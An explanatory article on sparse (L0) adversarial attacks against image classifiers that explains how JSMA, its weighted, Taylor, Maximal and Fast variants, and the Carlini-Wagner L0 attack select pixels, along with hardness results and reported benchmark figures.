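# Greedy pixel-selection L0 attacks: how JSMA, the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack and the one-pixel attack choose pixels, and what it costs not to take a choice back

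## What is an L0 attack, and why is it hard to find the fewest pixels?

An L0 attack makes an image classifier err by changing as few pixels as possible. Each changed pixel may take any colour, so the changes are often easy to see, but the rest of the image stays the same. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compares such changes to failing pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. Three early methods come up often in this literature. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) adds pixels step by step, the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack starts from the whole image and removes them, and the one-pixel attack uses evolutionary search to look for a single pixel. All three have too many possible changes to try every one.

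### Counting changed pixels

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier labels it wrongly. What "slightly" means depends on how one measures the distance between the original and the altered image. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. Here is a grey image of nine pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, next to an altered copy:

```
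original           altered
0.2  0.5  0.5      1.0  0.5  0.5
0.5  0.9  0.5      0.5  0.3  0.5
0.5  0.5  0.5      0.5  0.5  0.5
```

Two pixels differ, so the L0 distance is 2, and it would still be 2 if both had changed by only 0.01. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, here √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, here 0.8. Brightening all nine pixels of the original by 0.1 instead would raise the L0 distance to 9 but lower the L2 distance to 0.3 and the L-infinity distance to 0.1.

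Colour images complicate the count because each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. If a pixel goes from (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) to (1.0, 0.4, 0.0), one pixel has changed but two colour channels have. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its channels differs, and so do Croce and Hein. Other papers count channels, and Carlini and Wagner relax their rule when they compare against attacks that do so. Twelve changed channels may belong to as few as four pixels or as many as twelve, so a channel count gives only a range for the pixel count. Below, "L0 distance" means the pixel count unless the text says otherwise.

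### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can see

A classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label. For an image $x'$ with correct label $y$ and logits $f_j(x')$, the margin is

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x').$$

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model assigns any wrong label, which happens when the margin is negative. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model assigns one particular wrong label $t$, so it has to raise the logit of $t$ above all the others. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted change never needs more pixels than the smallest targeted change. Pixel counts from the two settings are therefore not directly comparable.

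Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute derivatives. The term "black-box" has more than one meaning. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, apply it to attacks that generate their examples without knowledge of the target model. Croce and Hein apply it to attacks that can query the model for its decision or its scores but cannot look inside it. The one-pixel attack is black-box in this second sense.

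White-box attacks usually rely on the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity such as the margin changes with each input value. The Jacobian is a matrix of these rates for all the classes, with one row per class and one column per input value. Its entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is $\partial f_j / \partial x_i$. A ten-class classifier of 32 by 32 colour images has a Jacobian of 10 rows and 3,072 columns. Multiplying the gradient at a pixel by the planned change to that pixel gives a first-order prediction of the change's effect.

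### Two versions of the problem

A minimum-norm attack tries to succeed with as few changed pixels as it can:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x') < 0, \quad 0 \le x' \le 1.$$

A fixed-budget attack receives a limit of $k$ pixels, the budget, and tries to succeed within it. It usually does so by pushing the margin as low as possible:

$$\min_{x'} \; m(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_0 \le k, \quad 0 \le x' \le 1.$$

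The condition $0 \le x' \le 1$ keeps every value in the legal range. A targeted attack replaces the margin condition with the requirement that $t$ have the highest logit.

An exact solver for either version would also solve the other. For example, raising the budget from 1 pixel until the solver first succeeds would give the minimum. This equivalence does not hold for practical attacks, because they are not exact. A minimum-norm attack that ends at 30 pixels fails under a budget of 24, even if a different search would have found a solution with 20.

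### Why trying everything is out of reach

The attacker has to choose a support, meaning the set of pixels to change, and then a colour for each pixel in it. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, which form 523,776 pairs, about 178 million triples and about 9.3 trillion sets of five. A computer that tested a million images per second would need more than three months to try every set of five with only one colour per pixel. If each pixel could take any of the eight extreme colours (every channel fully on or fully off), each set of five would have 8⁵ = 32,768 versions, and the same computer would need more than 9,000 years.

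L2 and L-infinity attacks also choose among an enormous number of images, but they can follow a gradient in small steps. The L0 count has no useful gradient. As a function of the change to a single pixel, it is 0 when the change is exactly zero and 1 everywhere else, so its slope is zero except at zero change, where the count jumps and has no slope. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, suggest that this is the main technical reason researchers have worked more with the other norms.

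The set of permitted images is also non-convex, so an attack cannot always move in a straight line from one permitted image to another without leaving the set. For example, if the budget is one pixel and two images each change a different pixel of the original, their average changes both pixels and exceeds the budget.

The margin does have a usable gradient, but a gradient is only reliable for small changes, and turning a pixel from black to white is a large one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the resulting error. For an image with $C$ colour channels, the first-order prediction for one pixel can differ from the true change in the margin by up to $\lambda C / 2$, where $\lambda$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as that pixel varies. The prediction is good where the margin is nearly linear, but it may have the wrong sign where the margin curves strongly.

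### What complexity theory proves

A large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard, since an algorithm may avoid checking most of them. Such an algorithm exists for linear classifiers. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study inputs that are either 0 or 1 and ask whether flipping at most $k$ of them changes the output. With a linear model, one can rank the inputs by how much each flip lowers the score and flip the top $k$. Suppose the weights are 3, −5 and −2, the input is (1, 0, 1) and the bias is 6, which gives a score of 7. Flipping the second input lowers the score by 5 and flipping the first lowers it by 3, which together bring it to −1. No single flip makes the score negative. The ranking is reliable because each flip changes the score by the same amount regardless of the other inputs' values.

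Inputs interact in a neural network, and Barceló and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete for such networks. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with the problem size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for at most $k$ points of a graph that together touch every edge. They build a network with one input per point that outputs 1 exactly when every edge has at least one endpoint switched on. Starting from the all-zero input, changing the output with $k$ flips is then the same as finding a vertex cover of $k$ points.

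The conditions are 0/1 inputs, two output classes and a fully connected network with ReLU activations (which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero). The network needs only a few layers.

Budgets are small in practice, but checking every set of $k$ among $n$ inputs still takes on the order of $n^k$ steps, and the exponent grows with the budget. Barceló and colleagues also study the problem in parameterized complexity, treating $k$ as a small parameter, and show that it stays hard for networks of six or more layers whose weights have limited precision. Under the theory's usual assumptions, this is evidence that the growing exponent is unavoidable.

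Finding a nearly smallest set is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ of the minimum, where $n$ is the number of hidden units. For $n = 1{,}000$, $\ln n$ is about 6.9, although the theorem concerns the limit of large $n$. The proof again uses 0/1 inputs. It encodes the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element, with one input per set and one hidden unit per element.

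For real-valued inputs, the paper states its theorem for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, not the pixel count. The L0 case also follows from its 0/1 network. Each hidden unit outputs at most 1, and the network's output is positive only if the $n$ hidden outputs sum to more than $n - 1$. None of them can then be zero, so every element must belong to at least one set whose input is above zero. The changed inputs must therefore form a set cover, whatever grey values the attacker picks.

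Ruan and colleagues make the often-cited claim that finding the L0 distance to the nearest adversarial example is NP-hard for real-valued images. But their proof only counts the evaluations that a grid search would need, $(1 + 1/\varepsilon)^n$ for $n$ pixels and a grid spacing of $\varepsilon$. This does not rule out a faster algorithm, so it does not establish that the problem is NP-hard.

The hardness proofs justify using heuristics, but they all concern the worst case, in which someone has built the network to encode a difficult puzzle. A trained image classifier may be much easier to attack, and the proofs don't show how many more pixels than the minimum a particular attack changes in a particular photograph.

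### Greedy search, and two meanings of "smallest"

The simplest heuristic is greedy search, which takes whatever looks best at each step and does not reconsider earlier choices. Forward selection starts with no pixels selected and adds the pixel, or the pair of pixels, that looks most useful. Backward elimination starts with all the pixels and removes the one that looks least useful. Croce and Hein make the same distinction between earlier attacks that enlarge a set of pixels until the label changes and those that start with a set that already changes the label and shrink it.

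To pick five pixels out of 1,024, forward selection scores 1,024 candidates, then 1,023, and so on, for a total of 5,110 scores, whereas trying every set of five would take 9.3 trillion. Removing one pixel at a time until five remain takes 1,019 steps and about 525,000 scores, though a single gradient computation can supply all the scores for one step.

Greedy search does not guarantee a minimum set, meaning a set such that no smaller one works. At best it guarantees a minimal set, from which no single pixel can be removed without the attack failing. A minimal set can be much larger than a minimum one. For example, the vertex cover network for a star-shaped graph might have one central point joined to ten outer points. Switching on the central input changes the output, so the minimum is one pixel. Switching on the ten outer inputs also works, and leaving out any of them leaves an edge uncovered,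 so those ten pixels are a minimal set. With a hundred outer points, this minimal set would be a hundred times the size of the minimum.

Even minimality takes care to establish. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, call a set of inputs minimal if some choice of values for them changes the label and no proper subset can do the same. Testing the removal of each input in turn is enough to establish this, provided a solver can decide whether some values of the remaining inputs still change the label. An attack that removes a pixel while holding the colours of the other pixels in the set fixed makes a weaker test, because the pixel may seem necessary when recolouring the others would make it unnecessary.

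### Success gives an upper bound, failure gives no bound

If an attack changes the label by altering 12 pixels, the true minimum is 12 or fewer, no matter how the attack found them. Running the classifier on the altered image confirms this. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as a way to construct an upper bound on robustness, but warn that the bound may be of little use when the attacks are weak and fail often.

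A failed attack does not prove that more pixels are needed. If a search with a budget of five finds nothing, a successful set of five may still exist among the trillions it never tried. In the star-shaped example, a search that considered only outer points would fail at a budget of five, although one pixel is enough. Proving that more than five pixels are necessary requires ruling out every set of five and every choice of colours. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) makes the same distinction for distances in general, noting that an adversarial example provides only a "loose upper bound" on the safe radius, while the absence of any example within a distance shows that the radius is larger.

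Such proofs are possible on a small scale. Ruan and colleagues obtain lower bounds by testing every set of $t$ pixels on a grid of values. To cover the values in between, they rely on a limit to how fast the network's output can change. For one photograph and the AlexNet classifier, their upper and lower bounds met at two pixels, which settled the minimum for that image. The number of sets grows so quickly that they stopped at $t = 3$ on digit images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. *BDD4BNN* (2021) reports exact safe distances for small binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. With the robustness threshold at zero, one image took 15 seconds on one network and more than 12 minutes on another, and several other runs ran out of time or memory.

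## How does JSMA choose the pixels it changes?

JSMA works by forward selection. It starts from the original image, changes the two pixels that look most useful, and repeats this until the classifier outputs the label the attacker chose. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it as a white-box attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) and tested it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. MNIST images are greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels, so the attack has 784 values to choose from.

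### From the Jacobian to a saliency map

JSMA begins every step by computing the Jacobian at the current image, which contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the input pixels. Papernot and colleagues call this Jacobian the forward derivative. Training uses derivatives of a loss with respect to the network's weights instead. The attacker can compute the forward derivative layer by layer with the chain rule.

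"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" illustrates the forward derivative with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. The network outputs 0.11 for the input (1, 0.37) and 0.95 for the input (1, 0.43). The derivative with respect to the second input spikes in this region and stays small wherever one of the inputs is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a slight change will flip the answer.

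For an image classifier, JSMA reduces the Jacobian to two numbers per pixel. For a target class $t$ and logits $f_j$, they are

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is how fast the target's logit rises as pixel $i$ gets brighter, and $b_i$ is how fast the other logits rise, added together. A pixel is worth brightening if $a_i$ is positive and $b_i$ is negative. The saliency map for increasing pixel values therefore gives pixel $i$ the score

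$$S^+_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0, \\ a_i \, |b_i| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A pixel with $a = 2$ and $b = -3$ scores 6, while a pixel with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ scores 0. To darken pixels instead, the attack uses a second map with the signs reversed:

$$S^-_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i > 0 \text{ or } b_i < 0, \\ |a_i| \, b_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

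The score ignores how much the pixel's value can still change, so it is not a first-order prediction of the change's effect. A pixel at 0.95 with a large derivative can outrank a black pixel with a smaller one, even though it has almost no room left to brighten. The score also treats all the other classes as equally important, although the target only has to overtake the highest of them. In an example from Carlini and Wagner, JSMA would not brighten a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10, because doing so also raises the logit of the least likely class by 15.

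### Why it changes two pixels at a time

Very few pixels meet both conditions on their own. Papernot and colleagues therefore score pairs, and add up the numbers of the two pixels before they check the signs:

$$(p^*, q^*) = \arg\max_{(p,q)} \; -\alpha\beta \quad \text{with} \quad \alpha = a_p + a_q > 0, \quad \beta = b_p + b_q < 0.$$

One pixel can then make up for a small flaw in the other. In the paper's example, the first pixel has $a = 5$ and $b = 0.1$, and it fails alone because brightening it raises the other logits slightly. The second has $a = -0.5$ and $b = -6$, and it fails because brightening it lowers the target's logit slightly. Together they have $\alpha = 4.5$ and $\beta = -5.9$, which satisfies both conditions and gives a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

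The same example shows how the rule can change an extra pixel for little gain. Suppose there are ten classes and the effect on the other nine logits is spread evenly. Brightening the first pixel alone then raises the target's logit relative to each of the others at a rate of 5 − 0.1/9 = 4.99. Brightening both gives 4.5 + 5.9/9 = 5.16, so the second pixel adds only 0.17 while doubling the L0 distance. The second pixel would help far more if most of its −6 effect were on the highest of the other logits, but the sum does not show how the effect is distributed.

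Papernot and colleagues write their formulas with the network's output probabilities but compute the derivatives from the logits, because the softmax function produces extreme derivative values. Carlini and Wagner call this version JSMA-Z. They call the version that uses the probabilities JSMA-F, and Papernot and colleagues later used it to test a defence. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) instead treat the probability version as the original. In their notation, the minus sign in "JSMA-F" means that the attack darkens pixels.

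Probabilities always sum to 1, so when JSMA uses them, any gain for the target class is an equal loss for the other classes combined, and $b_i = -a_i$ for every pixel. The score of a pair becomes $(a_p + a_q)^2$, and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest $a_i$. JSMA could find this pair by sorting the pixels, without searching over pairs.

It is unclear which version needs fewer changes, because experiments have given opposite results. Carlini and Wagner used the easiest target class for each image of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 colour photographs, and report averages of 20 changes with logits and 25 with probabilities. Wiyatno and Xu also used the easiest target but attacked a different network. For the brightening attack, they report 42.2 with logits and 15.5 with probabilities.

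### The loop, and the line that makes a choice final

The complete attack repeats four operations:

```
altered image = original image
search domain = all 784 pixels

while the predicted label is not t,
      the step limit is not reached,
      and the search domain is not empty:
    1. compute the Jacobian at the altered image
    2. find the best-scoring pair (p, q) in the search domain
    3. add theta to p and to q
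    4. take p out of the search domain if it is now 0 or 1;
       do the same for q
```

The attacker sets the step size $\theta$ and the maximum distortion $\Upsilon$, which is the largest percentage of pixels the attack may change. Since each step changes two pixels, the attack can take at most $\lfloor 784 \, \Upsilon / 200 \rfloor$ steps on an MNIST image.

A choice becomes final in operation 4. Papernot and colleagues use $\theta = +1$, which sets every chosen pixel to 1, whatever its previous value. The pixel is then saturated, meaning it has reached the end of its range, and it leaves the search domain in the same step. The loop never returns a pixel to the search domain or resets it to its original value. Papernot and colleagues call this a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking" and count the shrinking domain as an advantage, because it leaves fewer pairs to score.

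With a smaller $\theta$, a pixel stays available for longer. At $\theta = 0.25$, a pixel that starts at 0.4 rises to 0.65 the first time the attack chooses it, rises to 0.9 the second time, and saturates the third time. But $\theta$ keeps the same sign throughout the run, so the attack can never move a pixel back toward its original value. Papernot and colleagues chose $\theta = +1$ after finding that lower values increased the number of pixels changed.

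JSMA recomputes the Jacobian at every step, so each new choice takes the earlier changes into account. Suppose that by the tenth step, other changes have made the first pair of pixels unnecessary. The new Jacobian may even show that darkening those two pixels would now favour the target class. The attack cannot darken them, because it has removed both from the search domain and only brightens pixels in this run. It picks two more pixels, and the first two still count towards the L0 distance.

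### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. Their version classified 99.41% of the test images correctly. In a first trial, they took one image of each digit, set no limit on the distortion and tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine other digits. All 90 runs succeeded, whether the attack brightened or darkened pixels.

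The main experiment used 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets, with nine targets per image, for a total of 270,000 runs. Each run brightened pixels with $\theta = +1$ and a maximum distortion of 14.5%, which allows 56 steps, or 112 pixels. The attack reached its target in 97.10% of the runs. The successful runs changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784.

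The paper sets the cap at this level because a higher one barely raised the success rate. The cap is also near a limit that the paper reports for human recognition. Online participants named the digit correctly about 90% of the time when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of the time when it had changed more.

Some digits were harder to attack than others, and 1 and 7 were the hardest targets to reach. The class probabilities during the runs showed that the difficult combinations of original and target class needed their extra pixels to get the image out of the original class. After that, all combinations needed a similar number of further pixels to reach the target.

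Darkening worked less well on a larger sample than in the first trial. It succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 runs, and the successful runs had an average distortion of 3.62%. The paper suggests that removing bright pixels leaves the network less information for recognising any digit, including the target.

The 97% success rate depends on the network. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, trained a LeNet-5 with a test accuracy of 99.49%. Under the same 14.5% cap, JSMA succeeded in 87.34% of the runs on test images. On a second, slightly less accurate network, its success rate was 96.7%.

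### What the pair search costs

Scoring every pair of pixels takes the most computation in JSMA. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs at the first step. On colour images JSMA treats each colour channel of a pixel as a separate value, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and 4.7 million pairs.

JSMA's search over pairs takes too much computation to run on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner used images of 299 by 299 pixels with three channels, which makes 268,203 values and about 36 billion pairs. They estimated $2^{36}$ operations per step, which matches counting each pair in both orders. Since they could not run the attack at that size, they recorded it as failing on every ImageNet image. These failures reflect the size of the search and are not evidence that the network resists changes to a few pixels. Carlini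 and Wagner also tried leaving out the search over pairs, but the success rate fell sharply.

JSMA can run faster by scoring fewer pairs. Norton and Qi (2017), in *Adversarial-Playground*, introduce FJSMA (unrelated to the later FastJSMA), which requires one pixel of each pair to be among the top $k$ when ranked by the derivative of the target class. On the 10,000 MNIST test images with a maximum distortion of 15%, JSMA succeeded on 82.4% and took 0.745 seconds per image. FJSMA, with $k$ set to 15% of the pixels, succeeded on 81.6% and took 0.473 seconds. This doesn't solve the problem for large images, because the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of pixels if $k$ is a fixed share of them.

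In their tests, taking the highest-scoring pair at every step did not always lead to the best final result. With $k$ at 30% of the pixels and a maximum distortion of 25%, FJSMA succeeded on 90.1% of the images and full JSMA on 87.9%. FJSMA chooses from only some of the pairs that JSMA considers, so at any given image its best score can't be higher than JSMA's. The difference in success is small and comes from one network, and at a maximum distortion of 10% JSMA succeeded more often.

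### Better scores: Weighted and Taylor JSMA

Combey and colleagues keep the loop and repair the two weaknesses of the score. Their Weighted JSMA multiplies each competing class's derivative by the probability $P_k$ that the network currently gives to that class. They justify this with the derivative of the target's log-probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log P_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - P_t)\,\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \neq t} P_k \, \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

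A class with a probability near zero contributes almost nothing to this sum. In the paper's example, the first three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, the rest have 0, and the attacker wants the second class. Plain JSMA gives the first class, the third class and all the zero-probability classes the same influence. With the weights, the first class dominates, which is the only one the target still has to overtake. The weighted conditions also guarantee that a small enough change raises the target's probability, which the original conditions do not.

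Taylor JSMA also accounts for how much each pixel can still change. When the attack brightens pixels, it multiplies the derivatives at pixel $i$ by $1 - x_i$, which gives a first-order prediction of the effect of raising that pixel to 1. A derivative of 4 at a pixel with the value 0.95 then counts as 0.2, while a derivative of 1 at a black pixel counts as 1.

The table gives the results on correctly classified test images, with nine targets per image and at most 56 steps. The averages cover only successful runs.

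| Attack | MNIST: success | MNIST: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: channels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

Both variants also run faster than JSMA, mainly because they need fewer steps. Attacking 1,000 MNIST images one at a time took 3,964 seconds with JSMA and 2,797 seconds with Taylor JSMA.

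Neither variant can restore a pixel, because both drop the chosen pixel or pair from the search after a single change. The saving of about nine pixels per image on MNIST therefore comes from the better score alone, so at least that part of JSMA's excess is not due to irreversible choices. The averages probably understate the saving, because Taylor JSMA's average includes difficult cases in which JSMA failed.

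### More options at each step: Maximal JSMA

Plain JSMA uses a fixed target class and a fixed direction, either brightening or darkening pixels. Wiyatno and Xu's Maximal JSMA removes both restrictions. At each step, it evaluates every pixel pair for every class and both directions, then makes the best change overall. That change can raise the score of any wrong class or lower the score of the correct one. The attack is untargeted and stops as soon as the image is misclassified.

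Having more options per step did not always reduce the number of pixels changed. With $|\theta| = 1$, Maximal JSMA changed an average of 14.1 pixels on MNIST, against 17.9 for the brightening version of JSMA and 16.9 for the darkening version. But it changed more pixels than the brightening version on CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5) and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing (18.8 against 17.5). The comparison favours plain JSMA because Wiyatno and Xu ran it against the possible targets and kept the one that took the fewest steps.

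Maximal JSMA can move pixels both ways, so it is the only variant here that could undo a change. It records the direction of each pixel's last change to avoid moving pixels back and forth. In its pseudocode, a pixel leaves the search domain when it saturates or when it moves in the opposite direction from its previous change. With $|\theta| = 1$, a chosen pixel saturates at once, so the attack cannot return to it. With $|\theta| = 0.1$, the attack can raise a pixel by 0.1 and later lower it by 0.1, which removes the pixel from the search domain. The pixel is then back at its original value and no longer counts towards the L0 distance. But if the attack raised the pixel three times before lowering it, the pixel stays 0.2 above its original value and still counts.

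This limited ability to reverse did not produce sparser attacks. With $|\theta| = 0.1$ and a limit of 0.5 on the change to any one value, Maximal JSMA changed 31.5 pixels on average on MNIST, about twice as many as with full steps. The result is weak evidence about whether taking pixels back helps, because the smaller steps and the limit also weaken each change.

Combey and colleagues also applied their weights to this attack. On the first 1,000 test images of GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the weighted version succeeded on 99.37% with 15.52 changes on average, and the unweighted version on 98.44% with 18.99. Their pseudocode removes only the chosen pair from the search domain. If it is read literally, one of those pixels could be chosen again in a different pair and switched from one extreme to the other, but no step returns a pixel to its original value.

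### Two gradients instead of a pair search: FastJSMA

*FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an untargeted version of JSMA that runs on ImageNet. It replaces the Jacobian with two gradients. The first measures how each pixel could suppress the current class, and the second how it could excite the other classes. The attack scales both gradients to a comparable size, multiplies the first by the number of classes and adds the two. It then discards pixels with a weak total and changes the rest individually, so it never scores pairs.

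For a problem with $N$ classes, it also runs once for each of roughly the $\sqrt{N}$ most probable wrong classes (ten on CIFAR-10), with the first gradient biased towards that class. It stops at the first run that changes the label. If none does, it makes a final attempt without a preferred class.

On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, with a ResNet18 network and a limit of eight changed pixels, FastJSMA succeeded on 43.98% and took 339 microseconds per image. The untargeted version of JSMA succeeded on 43.79% and took 11,769 microseconds. Weighted JSMA succeeded most often, on 51.56%, but took 8,641 microseconds. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FastJSMA was 81 times as fast as JSMA and succeeded on 45.30% of images, against 43.87% for JSMA.

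On ImageNet, FastJSMA succeeded on 54.89% of the images with a budget of 196 pixels, while changing random pixels succeeded on 2.97%. JSMA and Weighted JSMA ran out of memory. Storing one four-byte score for each ordered pair of values in a 224 by 224 colour image would take about 91 gigabytes, and the graphics card had only 24. The paper gives this budget as about 0.78% of the image, but 196 of 50,176 pixels is 0.39%.

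FastJSMA is faster than JSMA but chooses pixels less well. With only one class to probe, its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 35.2%, well below JSMA's. It matches JSMA by making several attempts per image. It is also unclear how far its later choices adapt to earlier ones. Gao and colleagues state that the attack modifies one pixel per iteration, but their analysis of its computation counts only two gradient calculations. Raising the limit from 2 to 50 pixels increased the running time only from about 0.32 to 0.41 milliseconds. Computing new gradients for every pixel should have increased it much more, so the attack may select many pixels from the same gradients.

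Gao and colleagues describe no step that restores a changed pixel. Class probing allows several separate runs on an image, but a changed pixel stays changed within each run.

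## How does the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack remove pixels?

The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack works by backward elimination. It first finds an adversarial example that may change every pixel, then fixes the least useful pixels at their original values, and repeats this until it can no longer reach the target label. Each round runs the L2 attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced alongside the L0 attack. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, calls the method "the opposite of JSMA".

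### The inner attack

The L2 attack looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the classifier output the target label $t$. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x + \delta), \qquad h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{j \neq t} f_j(x') - f_t(x'),\; 0\Big).$$

Here $h$ is how far the target class's logit lies below the highest other logit, and it is zero once the target's logit reaches that level. The first term keeps the change small, and the constant $c$ sets the weight on $h$.

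If $c$ is too small, the attack stops short of the target. Suppose only one pixel may change, and the shortfall starts at 1 and falls by 2 for each unit of change, so a change of 0.5 is enough. With $c = 0.1$, the minimum is at a change of 0.1, leaving a shortfall of 0.8. Doubling $c$ to 0.2 and then 0.4 also fails, but at 0.8 the attack makes the full change of 0.5. A larger $c$ would give the same result here. In a real network, however, a large $c$ makes the first steps move quickly towards the target, regardless of the distance from the original image. On MNIST, the L2 attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. It always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the changes were larger.

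When Carlini and Wagner run the L2 attack on its own, they choose $c$ by binary search. Inside the L0 attack, they start $c$ at a very low value, such as $10^{-4}$, and double it until the L2 attack succeeds. If $c$ passes a fixed limit, such as $10^{10}$, they count the L2 attack as failed.

The shortfall uses logits because probabilities give a poor signal near the original image. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on the probabilities. Its average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end. The target's logit changes much more evenly, so one value of $c$ can work throughout.

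The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. It does this by writing each pixel value as

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

and searching over $w_i$, which can be any real number. A $w_i$ of 0 gives mid-grey, 2 gives 0.98 and −2 gives 0.02. The alternative of cutting off values outside the range can leave the search stuck, because a pixel far beyond the limit has a zero derivative and nothing pulls it back. With the tanh formula, the attack can use Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser that has no built-in way to handle limits. It rounds the result to the 256 levels of a real image afterwards. If rounding weakens the result, a greedy search adjusts one pixel value at a time.

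### The outer loop

Minimizing L2 distance can change more pixels than necessary. Suppose the shortfall is 1 and two pixels can reduce it, one at a rate of 2 and the other at a rate of 1. The smallest L2 change that works moves the first pixel by 0.4 and the second by 0.2, for an L2 distance of about 0.45. Moving only the first pixel also works, but it must move by 0.5, which is a larger L2 distance. The L2 attack therefore changes both pixels unless it is barred from changing the second.

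The outer loop does that by keeping a set of allowed pixels, which only shrinks:

```
allowed = all pixels
start   = original image

repeat:
    1. run the L2 attack from start, changing only allowed pixels
       and doubling c after each failure
    2. if c passes its limit, return the last successful image
    3. score each allowed pixel by its gradient times its change
    4. remove the least useful pixel from allowed,
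       which fixes it at its original value
    5. start = the image found in operation 1
```

In the two-pixel example, the first pixel accounts for 0.8 of the reduction and the second for 0.2. The loop fixes the second pixel at its original value, and the next L2 attack raises the change to the first from 0.4 to 0.5.

Starting each round from the previous solution saves a lot of computation, because fixing one more pixel usually changes the solution only a little. Carlini and Wagner report that this makes the L0 attack about as fast as a single run of their L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though it is much slower on ImageNet.

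### How the attack scores pixels

The score is the product $g_i \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$ and $g_i$ is the derivative of the shortfall at the adversarial image. It gives a first-order prediction of how much of the reduction in the shortfall came from that pixel. Here is an example with four pixels:

| Pixel | Original value | Change | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
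| A | 0.2 | +0.60 | −2.0 | −1.200 |
| B | 0.7 | −0.30 | +1.0 | −0.300 |
| C | 0.9 | +0.10 | −5.0 | −0.500 |
| D | 0.5 | +0.06 | −0.2 | −0.012 |

All four products are negative because each change lowers the shortfall. Carlini and Wagner's formula, $\arg\min_i g_i \delta_i$, selects the pixel with the smallest product. Taken literally, this would remove A, the most useful pixel. But their text makes clear that the attack should remove pixels with little effect, so the rule must mean the product closest to zero, which is D's. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* also describes the minimum score as the one with the least impact.

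A simpler rule would remove the pixel with the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner found that this gave an L0 distance 1.5 times as high. The example suggests one reason. After D, the simpler rule would remove C, which has changed by only 0.10. But C had no room to change further, and it contributes more than B does. When the L2 attack has fully converged, each pixel's change is proportional to its gradient unless the pixel has reached black or white. The two rules then rank all the other pixels in the same order, so only pixels at the limits can make their choices differ. Such pixels should become more common late in a run, when the attack has to change the classification using only a few pixels. The rankings can differ more widely if the L2 attack stops before it converges.

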